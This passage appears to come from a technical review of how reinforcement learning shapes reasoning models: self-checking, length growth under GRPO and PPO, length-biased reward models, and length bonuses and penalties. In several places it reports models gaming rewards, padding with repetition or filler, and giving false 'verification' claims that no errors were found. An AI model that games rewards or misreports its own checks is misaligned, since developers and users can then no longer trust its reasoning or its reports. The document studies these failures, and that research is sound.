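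Li and colleagues also intervened, on a larger set of the steps they had labelled confabulated. When they cut off the reasoning at such a step and asked for an answer, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The effect came from tasks such as logical deduction puzzles. They detected no difference on MATH-500 or on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In another test, they replaced one step with text from a different response and kept the rest of the reasoning. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. On PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, however, the loss was 8.8 points. These results are better evidence of dispensable text than the flat probabilities, but they do not show that checks in mathematics are dispensable.

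### Checks that spoil right answers

Checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw this when training Qwen2.5-32B with rewards for correct answers, and calls it an "Oops Moment". In one case the model had the right answer, wrote that it would double-check, added an irrelevant condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs, and changed its answer to 15. In the other it re-examined the problem and changed a right answer to 17. Qwen Pilot describes the phenomenon as prevalent, but two cases don't show how often it happens.

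In a few of Kang and colleagues' results, the final answers were less accurate than the first candidate answers. On the AMC problems, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7%. Across 332 responses, that means about seven more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Li and colleagues tried to force a check by adding "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished reasoning. On 40 PrOntoQA problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped from 87.5% to 65.0%. On GPQA-Diamond it rose from 0% to 40%, but those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The initial score of zero suggests that the model had often failed to give a usable answer, and the extra text may have helped it finish more than it helped it find mistakes.

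A made-up example illustrates the balance between repairing and spoiling answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and checks every answer once. Suppose also that the checks repair 10% of the wrong answers and spoil 1% of the right ones.

| First answer | Number | Changed by the check | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 8 spoiled | 792 |
| Wrong | 200 | 20 repaired | 180 |

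The net gain is 12 right answers, and accuracy rises from 80% to 81.2%. If a is the accuracy before checking, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, the gain per question is

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Checking has no net effect on accuracy when a = r/(r + s), where a is the accuracy before checking, r is the share of wrong answers that checking repairs, and s is the share of right answers it spoils. With r at 10% and s at 1%, this happens at about 91% accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the same checks would repair 5 answers in 1,000 and spoil 9 or 10. A habit of checking can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Kang et al. and Long et al. both found that models tend to reflect more on easier problems, where fewer answers need repair.

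### Is a check that only confirms worth making?

In the constructed example, the checks correct one error in ten, although 972 of the 1,000 leave the answer as it was and only 2% are corrective. Sceptics call checking redundant because of similar figures. But even a perfect checker, which repaired all 200 wrong answers and spoiled none, would confirm the first answer 80% of the time. The share of confirmatory checks mostly reflects how often the first answer is right. To judge the checking itself, researchers need to measure separately how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones.

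The main reply to the sceptics is that a model has to either check or move on before it is clear whether its answer is right. A check that confirms a right answer may still have been a sensible use of tokens, just as a medical test can be worth taking even if it comes back negative.

A confirmation is stronger evidence when the check is better at finding errors. In the example, 792 of the 972 unchanged answers are right, so a confirmation raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only 81.5%. If the checks repaired half of the wrong answers, a confirmation would raise it to about 89%. The padded sentence about having "verified the result" would leave it at 80%.

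Some evidence suggests that models keep checking because they are unsure. Cheng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each proposed answer and found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated high confidence from low. Pushing the activity towards high confidence after an answer led to about four fewer restatements and 1,300 fewer tokens. Pushing it towards low confidence had the opposite effect. Accuracy changed little in either case, so much of the extra confirmation seems to have been unnecessary.

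A model's past checks can also help predict which new ones are likely to be wasted. Long and colleagues built a store of one model's past rechecks, each labelled by whether it had found an error. When the model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar ones and, if those had rarely found errors, inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% while maintaining accuracy. Uncertainty about an answer can justify checking it once, but it is a weaker reason to repeat a kind of check that has almost never found an error.

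## Why do responses grow longer when nobody rewards length?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, although it was rewarded only for its final answer and format. Guo and colleagues, who released the model in January 2025, interpreted this as a sign that it had learned to solve harder problems by thinking for longer. Other groups saw the same growth in smaller models, and many interpreted it the same way.

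Longer reasoning may well help a model get answers right. But responses can also grow longer because the training algorithm weights long and short ones differently, or because the reward comes from a learned model that gives higher scores to long text. A learned reward model cannot explain why R1-Zero's responses grew, because its reward came from fixed rules.

### The division by length in GRPO

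GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses, so each token in a longer response gets less weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this as a possible cause of length growth. Suppose two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets −1/200, or −0.005, in a 200-token response, but only −0.0005 in a 2,000-token response. If both responses were right, with an advantage of +1, their tokens would get +0.005 and +0.0005 respectively.

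The shares add up to −1 in both wrong responses, but GRPO still pushes against the long one only a tenth as hard as against the short one. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The standard policy gradient multiplies this sum by the advantage, so every token gets the full −1, however many there are. GRPO multiplies the sum by the advantage divided by the length.

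The table below shows the idealised update from the covariance rule for four equally likely responses, with advantage divided by length as the reward and a step size of 20.

| Response | Tokens | Weight per token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +0.005 | 25% | 27.5% |
| Right | 2,000 | +0.0005 | 25% | 25.25% |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.005 | 25% | 22.5% |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.0005 | 25% | 24.75% |

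Right and wrong answers both average 1,100 tokens before the update. Afterwards, right answers average about 1,062 and wrong ones about 1,143, but the overall mean is still 1,100. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the division makes wrong answers longer and right ones shorter without changing the overall mean, as long as both start with the same spread of lengths.

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response's length, and it drops the division by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics with each version. Responses lengthened under both while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five sets of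 test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text showed a similar contrast.

The four-response example does not predict that GRPO's average length will keep rising. It did keep rising, and part of the reason may be that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one response in a group of 16 is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division multiplies every advantage by about 4.1. If eight are right, the multiplier is 2. GRPO therefore gives about twice as much weight to questions the model rarely or almost always solves as to those it solves half the time. If the rarely solved questions need long solutions, the extra weight could lengthen responses too. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division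 by response length, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't show how much either contributed.

Code for PPO, the older method, often has the same division by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five popular open-source versions and found that all five divide by the length of the response, even though PPO's formula only adds up each token's contribution. They suspect a habit from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because programs pack text into windows of a fixed size. Two well-known replications of R1-Zero's growth in response length, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used such code. So longer responses under PPO do not rule out the division as a cause.

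### A variant in which the division shortens responses

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, agree that the bias exists but consider it minor in GRPO. They argue that the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance, as they do in the table. They did not test this by training GRPO with and without the division.

Their experiments are mainly about Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), where they think the bias is serious. GRPO uses the ratio of new to old probability for each token, while GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, with each algorithm, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO.

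Liu, Yin and colleagues blame the clip, which limits how far a single round can move a probability. GSPO clips whole responses, so when a response's ratio leaves the allowed range, all its tokens drop out of the update. They also followed the common practice of setting a wider limit above 1 (0.0025) than below it (0.002). The upper limit applies to right answers and the lower one to wrong answers, so more wrong answers drop out. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

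The corrected version of GSPO multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which gives every token equal weight again, as Dr. GRPO does. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's responses averaged 2,611 tokens under GSPO and 3,940 under the corrected version. The averages for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct were 6,757 and 11,014. Accuracy was also higher under the corrected version, rising from 37.3% to 41.3% for the smaller model over four sets of problems, and from 68.0% to 80.0% for the larger one over two years of the AIME.

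Much the same correction therefore shortened responses in one study and lengthened them in the other. The division can raise or lower the average length, depending on whether right or wrong answers carry more weight in the update. The two groups also interpret length differently. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat faster growth in length as a sign of a more capable model, and their accuracy figures fit that view. But the correction also lets the model learn more from long right answers, so the extra tokens may not be what raised its accuracy.

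### The argument about PPO

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) derive a similar preference from the mathematics of PPO. A token's advantage in PPO is a weighted sum of the reward-predicting network's errors from that token on, where an error l tokens later has weight λ^l. Developers often set λ to 0.95, so an error 100 tokens later has only 0.6% of its full weight. A reward at the end of a response therefore acts mostly on the last few dozen tokens.

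Let R be the final reward minus the last prediction, and let T be the number of tokens. For a long response, the reward contributes about R/(1 − λ) to the sum of the advantages, which is 20R when λ is 0.95. The average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is then in proportion to

$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error term. If R is −0.5, a wrong response of 200 tokens has a loss of 0.05 and one of 2,000 tokens has a loss of 0.005. If R is positive, the shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the answer is wrong and short ones when it is right.

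The T in this formula comes from averaging the loss over the response. If the program summed the token losses instead, the total would be about −20R at any length, and the preference would disappear, apart from the error term. Fatemi and colleagues have therefore largely rederived the flaw that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in PPO code, and they note that their own analysis does not cover GRPO.

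Fatemi and colleagues tested the argument by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer, which they call direct evidence that reducing the loss drives length growth. But when the reward is constant, the loss formula gives a lower value whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause, so the correlation can't show which caused the other. The experiment does show that the extra text cannot have spread by leading to right answers, because no response was ever right.

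### Do harder problems need longer reasoning?

Some problems take more steps than others, and if longer attempts at the same question are right more often, an outcome reward will lengthen responses even if the loss has no flaw. An average over different questions doesn't show whether a longer attempt at any one of them is more or less likely to succeed, because hard questions lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. Fatemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's right answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong answers 10,436, but longer attempts at the same question may still be right more often.

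Experiments that vary question difficulty have a similar problem, because two explanations predict longer responses on harder questions. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four sets of AIME problems, which it initially solved between 6% and 38% of the time. Responses shortened fastest on the easiest set and lengthened on the hardest. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO shortened responses when they trained on a mixed set of questions about images, and lengthened them when they added competition mathematics. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics requires. But harder questions also produce more failures, and a loss that divides by length favours longer failures over shorter ones.

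Comparing different losses on the same questions gives clearer evidence. With Dr. GRPO, responses still grew longer while the reward was rising, as we would expect if some of the extra steps were useful. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, which is harder to explain by useful extra steps.

Another approach is to separate the effects of learning from right and wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) did this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Countdown puzzle with a simplified method. In one version, they trained the model only to make its right responses more probable. In another, they also trained it to make its wrong responses less probable. Response length stayed about the same in the first version. In the second, wrong responses shortened at first and then grew much longer, as they did under GRPO, while right responses lengthened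 only slightly.

Samineni and colleagues blame the way GRPO spreads the advantage evenly over the tokens and scales it by length. Spreading it evenly can't be enough on its own, because Dr. GRPO also gives every token the same advantage. Part of the growth may also come from which problems remain unsolved. The model that learned from both right and wrong answers solved about 66% of the test puzzles, compared with 54% for the model that learned only from right answers. As a model improves, its remaining failures are on harder problems. If it writes more on those, its wrong answers will get longer on average even if its response to each problem doesn't.

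The division is probably not the only reason that learning from wrong answers leads to longer responses. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on only right answers and another on only wrong answers, then tested both with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768. A larger loss of accuracy under the lower limit suggests that a model relies more on long responses. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points, and the one trained on right answers lost 3.8. When they repeated the training with the length bias removed, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points, so most of the gap remained. This evidence is indirect because it consists of accuracy scores, not response lengths, and the differences are small.

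Knowing why responses grow longer doesn't tell us how much of that length is useful. Fatemi and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models further with PPO on just eight problems from the MATH training set, with no length penalty.

| Model size and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
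| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 3,718 | 2,041 | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10,510 | 6,632 | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 5,674 | 3,220 | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 1,093 | 701 | 50.7% | 58.1% |

Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy was preserved. Average accuracy over the four tests did rise slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In mathematics, responses became 37% to 63% shorter, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six comparisons. Most of the missing text seems to have been unnecessary for these problems, but probably not all of it.

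R1-Zero's responses could therefore have grown longer partly because of useful reasoning and partly because of the loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their correction on far smaller models, so they cannot say how R1-Zero would have developed with it. They also examined responses to 500 MATH questions from R1-Zero and its base model, which already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

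### Reward models that prefer long answers

A request for advice or an essay has no single right answer that a program can look up. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between two responses and gives each new response a score. If people tend to choose the longer response, perhaps because it contains more detail, the network can learn to give higher scores for length itself. Reinforcement learning then makes responses longer, as the covariance rule predicts.

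Researchers had seen responses grow longer during training before the current reasoning models. Singhal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer responses accounted for much of the rise in reward during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models.

A more recent paper, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), separates the effect of the reward from that of the loss. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same version of PPO in every run, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended conversation. The reward came from an answer grader or from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Every token in a batch had equal weight, and λ was 1, so neither the division by length nor the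 λ in Fatemi and colleagues' argument could favour long failures.

Yin and colleagues measured response length on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The models that learned from the reward model wrote longer responses as their training prompts became more open-ended, so the reward model's preference is only part of the cause. Apart from the result, answers to a maths problem have less room to differ than answers to a request for advice, which can run from a paragraph to several pages. Open-ended prompts therefore give the reward model more differences in length to act on.

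Longer answers to open-ended requests may be better. On Arena-Hard, another set of such requests, a judge model preferred responses from the model trained on conversation over GPT-4's responses 79.4% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the model trained on mathematics with an answer grader. A statistical adjustment for length and formatting lowered these figures to 77.0% and 62.8%, narrowing the gap only from 15.2 points to 14.2. As far as the adjustment is reliable, very little of the conversation-trained model's advantage came from length or formatting.

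In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models to write their reasoning and their answer in separate sections. A reward model scored responses to everyday requests from −5 to 5. On these requests, the answers kept getting longer, but the models wrote little or no substantive reasoning before them. The version of GRPO they used gives equal weight to every token in a group, so dividing by each response's length can't explain the growth. Zeng and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model and class it as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted.

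To counter this, they added a length penalty, part of which depends on how much longer the answer is than the reasoning. This part starts at a difference of 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048. If the model writes a 2,000-token answer after 500 tokens of reasoning, the difference of 1,500 gives a penalty of about 0.64, which the training doubles to 1.29. The model could avoid this penalty by shortening the answer, but also by adding 988 tokens of reasoning of any quality. The penalty is meant to make the model think more, but in such cases it rewards longer reasoning whether or not the added text checks anything.

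### Regressing out length

A common correction is to estimate how much of a score comes from length and subtract it. The developers collect many responses with their scores and fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length. The slope of the line is

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{score}, \text{length})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})}$$

They then replace each score with the score minus b times the length. The corrected score does not covary with length in their data, so a small update on similar responses should not change the average length.

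The correction assumes that length has no legitimate connection with quality. That assumption fails in the constructed example from the section on covariance, where checking and length have a covariance of 0.55 and length has a variance of 1.85. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a check and, because of a bias towards long text, another 0.2 points per thousand tokens. The fitted slope is 0.2 + 0.55/1.85, or about 0.50. Only 0.2 of this is bias, and the other 0.30 appears because checks and length go together.

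Subtracting the full slope therefore removes the bias and a further 0.30 points per thousand tokens. This is the penalty that held length constant in the earlier example and left only about 35% of the push towards checking.

Including checks as a second variable in the regression would solve the problem in this example. The slope for length would then be 0.2, and subtracting the effect of length would leave the whole reward for checking. But the developers would need to recognise real checks reliably, which they can't do by counting words such as "verify".

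Fitting one line across different questions can cause the opposite error. In the MATH-500 figures from Fatemi and colleagues, wrong answers were about three times as long as right ones, at least partly because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. A line fitted to scores like these would slope downwards as length increased. Subtracting this negative slope times the length would add more to the scores of longer responses, so the correction would reward the model for writing more. Comparing only responses to the same question avoids this.

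ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) builds the separation into the reward model. Training makes one of the model's two outputs correlate with length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it, and the developers discard the length output before reinforcement learning. This removes the need to fit a line afterwards, but relies on the same assumption. If responses with real checks are usually longer, an output that must be uncorrelated with length cannot fully reward those checks.

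## Does rewarding longer reasoning produce more checking?

Reward models that give longer answers higher scores lengthen responses by accident. Some developers have rewarded length on purpose, hoping that the model would use the extra length to check its work, drop failed attempts and try other approaches.

By the covariance rule, rewarding length should increase checking at first. In the constructed example with four types of response, checking and length had a covariance of 0.55. A reward of 1 for every thousand tokens, with the same step size of 0.1, would therefore raise the checking rate from 50% to about 55.5% in one update. If one response in a thousand is 8,000 tokens of repetition without a check, the checking rate still rises to about 80% after nine updates. But each update also makes the repetition about 1.5 times as common relative to the longest checked responses. The repetition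 becomes more common than those responses after 15 updates, and the checking rate is down to 12% after 20.

### The cosine reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The resulting model already wrote too much. They then trained it using PPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and its accuracy in training collapsed.

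Their replacement, the cosine reward, depends on the length L as well as the answer:

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here r₀ is the reward for a response of zero length, and r_L is the reward as the length approaches the limit, L_max. As responses got longer in the main experiments, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the limit got −10.

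| Length as a share of the limit | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | −10 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −5 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1 | 0 |

The cosine reward is meant to make the model brief when it can solve a problem and keep it thinking when it can't. But length changes the reward for a wrong answer ten times as much as it changes the reward for a right one. Even if extra tokens had no effect on accuracy, longer responses would earn more on average on any question the model answered correctly less than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%.

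The cosine reward steadied the length of responses, and accuracy on the test problems improved. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of branching to another approach. They also noticed that the push towards longer responses was strongest when accuracy was low, as the formula implies.

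They countered the repetition with a penalty of 0.05 on every token in any run of 40 tokens that had already occurred in the response. Copying a 200-token passage would lower the reward by 10 points, as much as the range of the reward for wrong answers. They also discounted the penalty by 1% per token, so that a token 500 places before the repetition receives less than 1% of it. This gives the model a more precise signal about which text to avoid. Responses became shorter and test accuracy rose. But the penalty only catches exact copying, so a model could still write that the addition looks right in ten different ways.

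Yeo and colleagues credit the cosine reward and the repetition penalty with encouraging branching and backtracking, but their counts provide little evidence for this. They report no counts for backtracking, and the word "alternatively" became rarer as training under the cosine reward went on. It became more common when they also discounted the reward for the answer by 1% per token, but then the model abandoned approaches too quickly. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.4% before reinforcement learning, 57.8% after training without the discount, and 47.9% after training with it.

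### A separate bonus for exploration

In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) kept the bonus for longer reasoning independent of whether the answer was right. They call their method Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play (RLSP), and its reward is

$$R = 0.8 \times \text{correct} + 0.2 \times R_{\text{ex}}$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and R_ex is the exploration bonus. Early in training, when right answers are rare, the bonus gives the model something to learn from. It also offsets the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which adds up over the tokens and so costs long responses more.

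The simplest bonus is −C/L, where C is a constant and L is the number of tokens. It flattens out as responses get longer, so going from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises the bonus ten times as much as going from 2,000 to 2,500. Even so, the models often learned to increase their bonus by repeating themselves. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried a bonus based on GPT-4o's rating of the effort and creativity in a response.

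With the outcome reward alone, Ye and colleagues saw signs of search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, but not in the same model on coding or in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. When they added the length bonus, signs of search appeared in both of those settings too. However, they measured search by response length in these comparisons, and a reward for length should increase length whatever the model writes. The direct evidence of checking and backtracking is a handful of sample responses, and these are mixed.

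In one sample, Llama finds the line through two points and then substitutes both points into its equation. This is a real check because it would have revealed a wrong slope. The model then writes 14 more steps that mostly restate the result, and it claims to have reviewed the calculations and found no errors.

Another problem is to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The model trained only on outcomes wrongly answers 2/9. The model with the length bonus reaches the correct answer, 1/2, at step 7 and continues for another 16 steps. Step 8 contains the false claim that only one of the ten possible endings is divisible by 4. Step 9, labelled as verification, confirms this claim while listing five endings that are divisible by 4. The checks did not contribute to the correct answer.

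The best example of catching an error is a geometry problem about a rectangle. The model calculates that one side has length zero, rejects this as impossible and goes back. It reaches the right answer, 141, but its new derivation combines two false equations whose errors cancel. In another sample, which Ye and colleagues present as a failure, the model goes back because its answer isn't a whole number. It then leaves out part of the problem and answers 33 instead of 22.

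The accuracy results don't isolate the effect of rewarding length either. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 13.3% to 23.3% on the 2024 AIME, or three more problems out of 30, but Ye and colleagues report no comparison with a 32B model trained on outcomes alone. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 50.6% to 73.4%. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on long solutions, which raised accuracy to 70.2% before reinforcement learning began. The final stage used GPT-4o's ratings instead of the length bonus.

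### Three ways to pay for length

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, compared different length rewards on the same model. They used data from Netflix, where human annotators had answered yes or no to questions such as whether a user's request breaks a sensitivity guideline. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and rewarded only answers that matched the annotators', its reasoning became shorter and its answers worse. They tried three ways of restoring the length:

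- An unlimited bonus that grew with every token.
- A penalty for every token by which the response fell short of a target length.
- A bonus of 0.0002 per token, paid only if the answer was right and the response was shorter than 1,000 tokens.

The table gives results for the sensitivity question and for judging whether a title from the catalogue answers a user's request. Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight on the yes and no categories, and its maximum is 1.

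| Training | Macro-F1, sensitivity | Tokens | Macro-F1, titles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Unlimited bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Target length | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Bonus for right answers only | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

With the unlimited bonus, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the maximum length. With the target, it wrote coherent but useless filler and then guessed. Any response that reached the target avoided the penalty, even if it was wrong or mostly filler. Filler is easier to write than reasoning, so the model could satisfy the length term without learning to reason better. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. Its penalty for each token short of a minimum length kept the reasoning from shrinking,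 but the model did no better than one that had only been fine-tuned on worked examples.

Giving the bonus only for right answers produced responses about as long as the target did, but with much better answers. Long wrong responses were no longer rewarded for their length, but in right responses the bonus still rewarded filler as much as reasoning. Dong and colleagues did not count checks, and they leave to future work whether the written reasoning really produces the answers. Their result is evidence that a length bonus can improve answers, but not that it increases checking.

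Restricting the bonus to right answers is not enough either. In one of Yeo and colleagues' experiments, the reward for a right answer rose with length from 0 to 10, while a wrong answer got 0 at any length. Responses quickly became much longer, and accuracy fell because the model became worse at stopping before the limit. Dong and colleagues' bonus was much smaller, adding at most 0.2 to a reward of 1, and it disappeared at 1,000 tokens.

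### Length or behaviour?

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tests whether length itself improves reasoning by comparing pairs of responses that follow the same plan but differ in length. In ordinary samples from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, longer responses were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25, largely because the model wrote more on its harder attempts. When the plan was the same, length had almost no effect on accuracy for most models. Longer versions did better in a few cases, but elaboration and restatement never distinguished the better response from the worse one.

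Gandhi and colleagues studied the same question by changing what a model wrote before reinforcement learning. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the Countdown puzzle for 250 rounds of PPO, with four responses per puzzle. A right answer earned 1 and the correct format earned 0.1, with no reward for length or for any reasoning behaviour.

Both models started with low scores. Around round 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Before training, Qwen had also shown more of all four behaviours (checking, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining) than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one, but still did little backtracking.

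To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models by fine-tuning them on a small set of examples before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with instructions to use only certain behaviours. One set contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one contained all four behaviours. Each set had 1,000 examples. The models then went through the same reinforcement learning as before.

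| Priming | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | Llama about 30%, Qwen about 60% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains for both models, with Llama able to match or exceed unprimed Qwen |
| Solutions with all four behaviours but wrong answers | The same performance as with right answers |
| Empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, as many as in the solutions with all four behaviours | About 30–35% |

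The last two rows are the controls. Llama primed on long responses filled with placeholder tokens instead of reasoning ended up no better than unprimed Llama. Priming with an empty chain of thought harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours. So the extra length in the examples can't explain the gains.

More surprisingly, priming the model with wrong solutions worked. The model needed examples of trying something, noticing that it failed and trying again, but the examples apparently didn't have to reach right answers, because later training could reward them.

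The placeholder control does not rule out that ordinary working of the same length, without checking or backtracking, would have helped as much. Another experiment by Gandhi and colleagues makes this less likely. They used a language model to sort mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviours, and rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained one copy of Llama further on 8.3 million tokens from pages with the behaviours, and another copy on the same number of tokens from pages with very few. After reinforcement learning, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

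These experiments provide less evidence about checking than about backtracking, because every set of solutions that showed any of the behaviours included backtracking, and none showed checking alone. When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, which suggests that checks were useful in Countdown. But a check in Countdown only requires comparing a number with the target, and checks in a proof are rarely as easy or as reliable.

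### Priming before training

The covariance rule explains why a model's starting behaviour matters so much. Suppose a share q of responses contain checks, and that responses are right with probability a₁ if they contain one and a₀ if they don't. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the covariance between checking and reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \text{check}) = q(1-q)(a_1 - a_0)$$

If responses with checks are right 20 percentage points more often than those without, the covariance between checking and correctness is 0.05 when half the responses contain checks, but only about 0.002 when 1% do. The outcome reward therefore increases checking about 25 times as fast in the first case. Priming raises the share of responses that contain checks, and the reward can then reinforce checking if it leads to more right answers. A length bonus gives a model room to check, but it reinforces any long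 text the model already writes, including repetition.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a behaviour that a model already has. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses already included some rechecking, by rewarding correct answers with no bonus for length. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" became no more common. Separately, they fine-tuned the same base model on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, and it reached 84.0% without any reinforcement learning. Because those solutions came from a stronger model, it could have learned mathematics from them as well as habits of reasoning.

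Priming can also add more of a behaviour than developers want. The developers of Ministral 3, a family of small open models, mixed long chains of thought into the fine-tuning data for their chat models. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a larger share of this data raised science and mathematics test scores but also led to excessive reflection and backtracking, which the developers considered unnatural in a general-purpose chat model.

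## Does penalising length remove checking?

A length penalty can remove most of the visible checking on easy problems and leave much of it on hard ones, because checking can raise the outcome reward more on hard problems. In the constructed example with four types of response, those with a check averaged 3,600 tokens and those without averaged 1,400. A penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens therefore lowers the reward for checked responses by an extra 0.22 on average, and they must be right 22 percentage points more often to offset it. Checking can add that much on a question the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time without checking, even a perfect check could add only 5 points.

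### The length reward of Kimi k1.5

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in January 2025, learned from a length reward that compares each response with the others to the same question. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, use it in this form:

$$\lambda_i = 1 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

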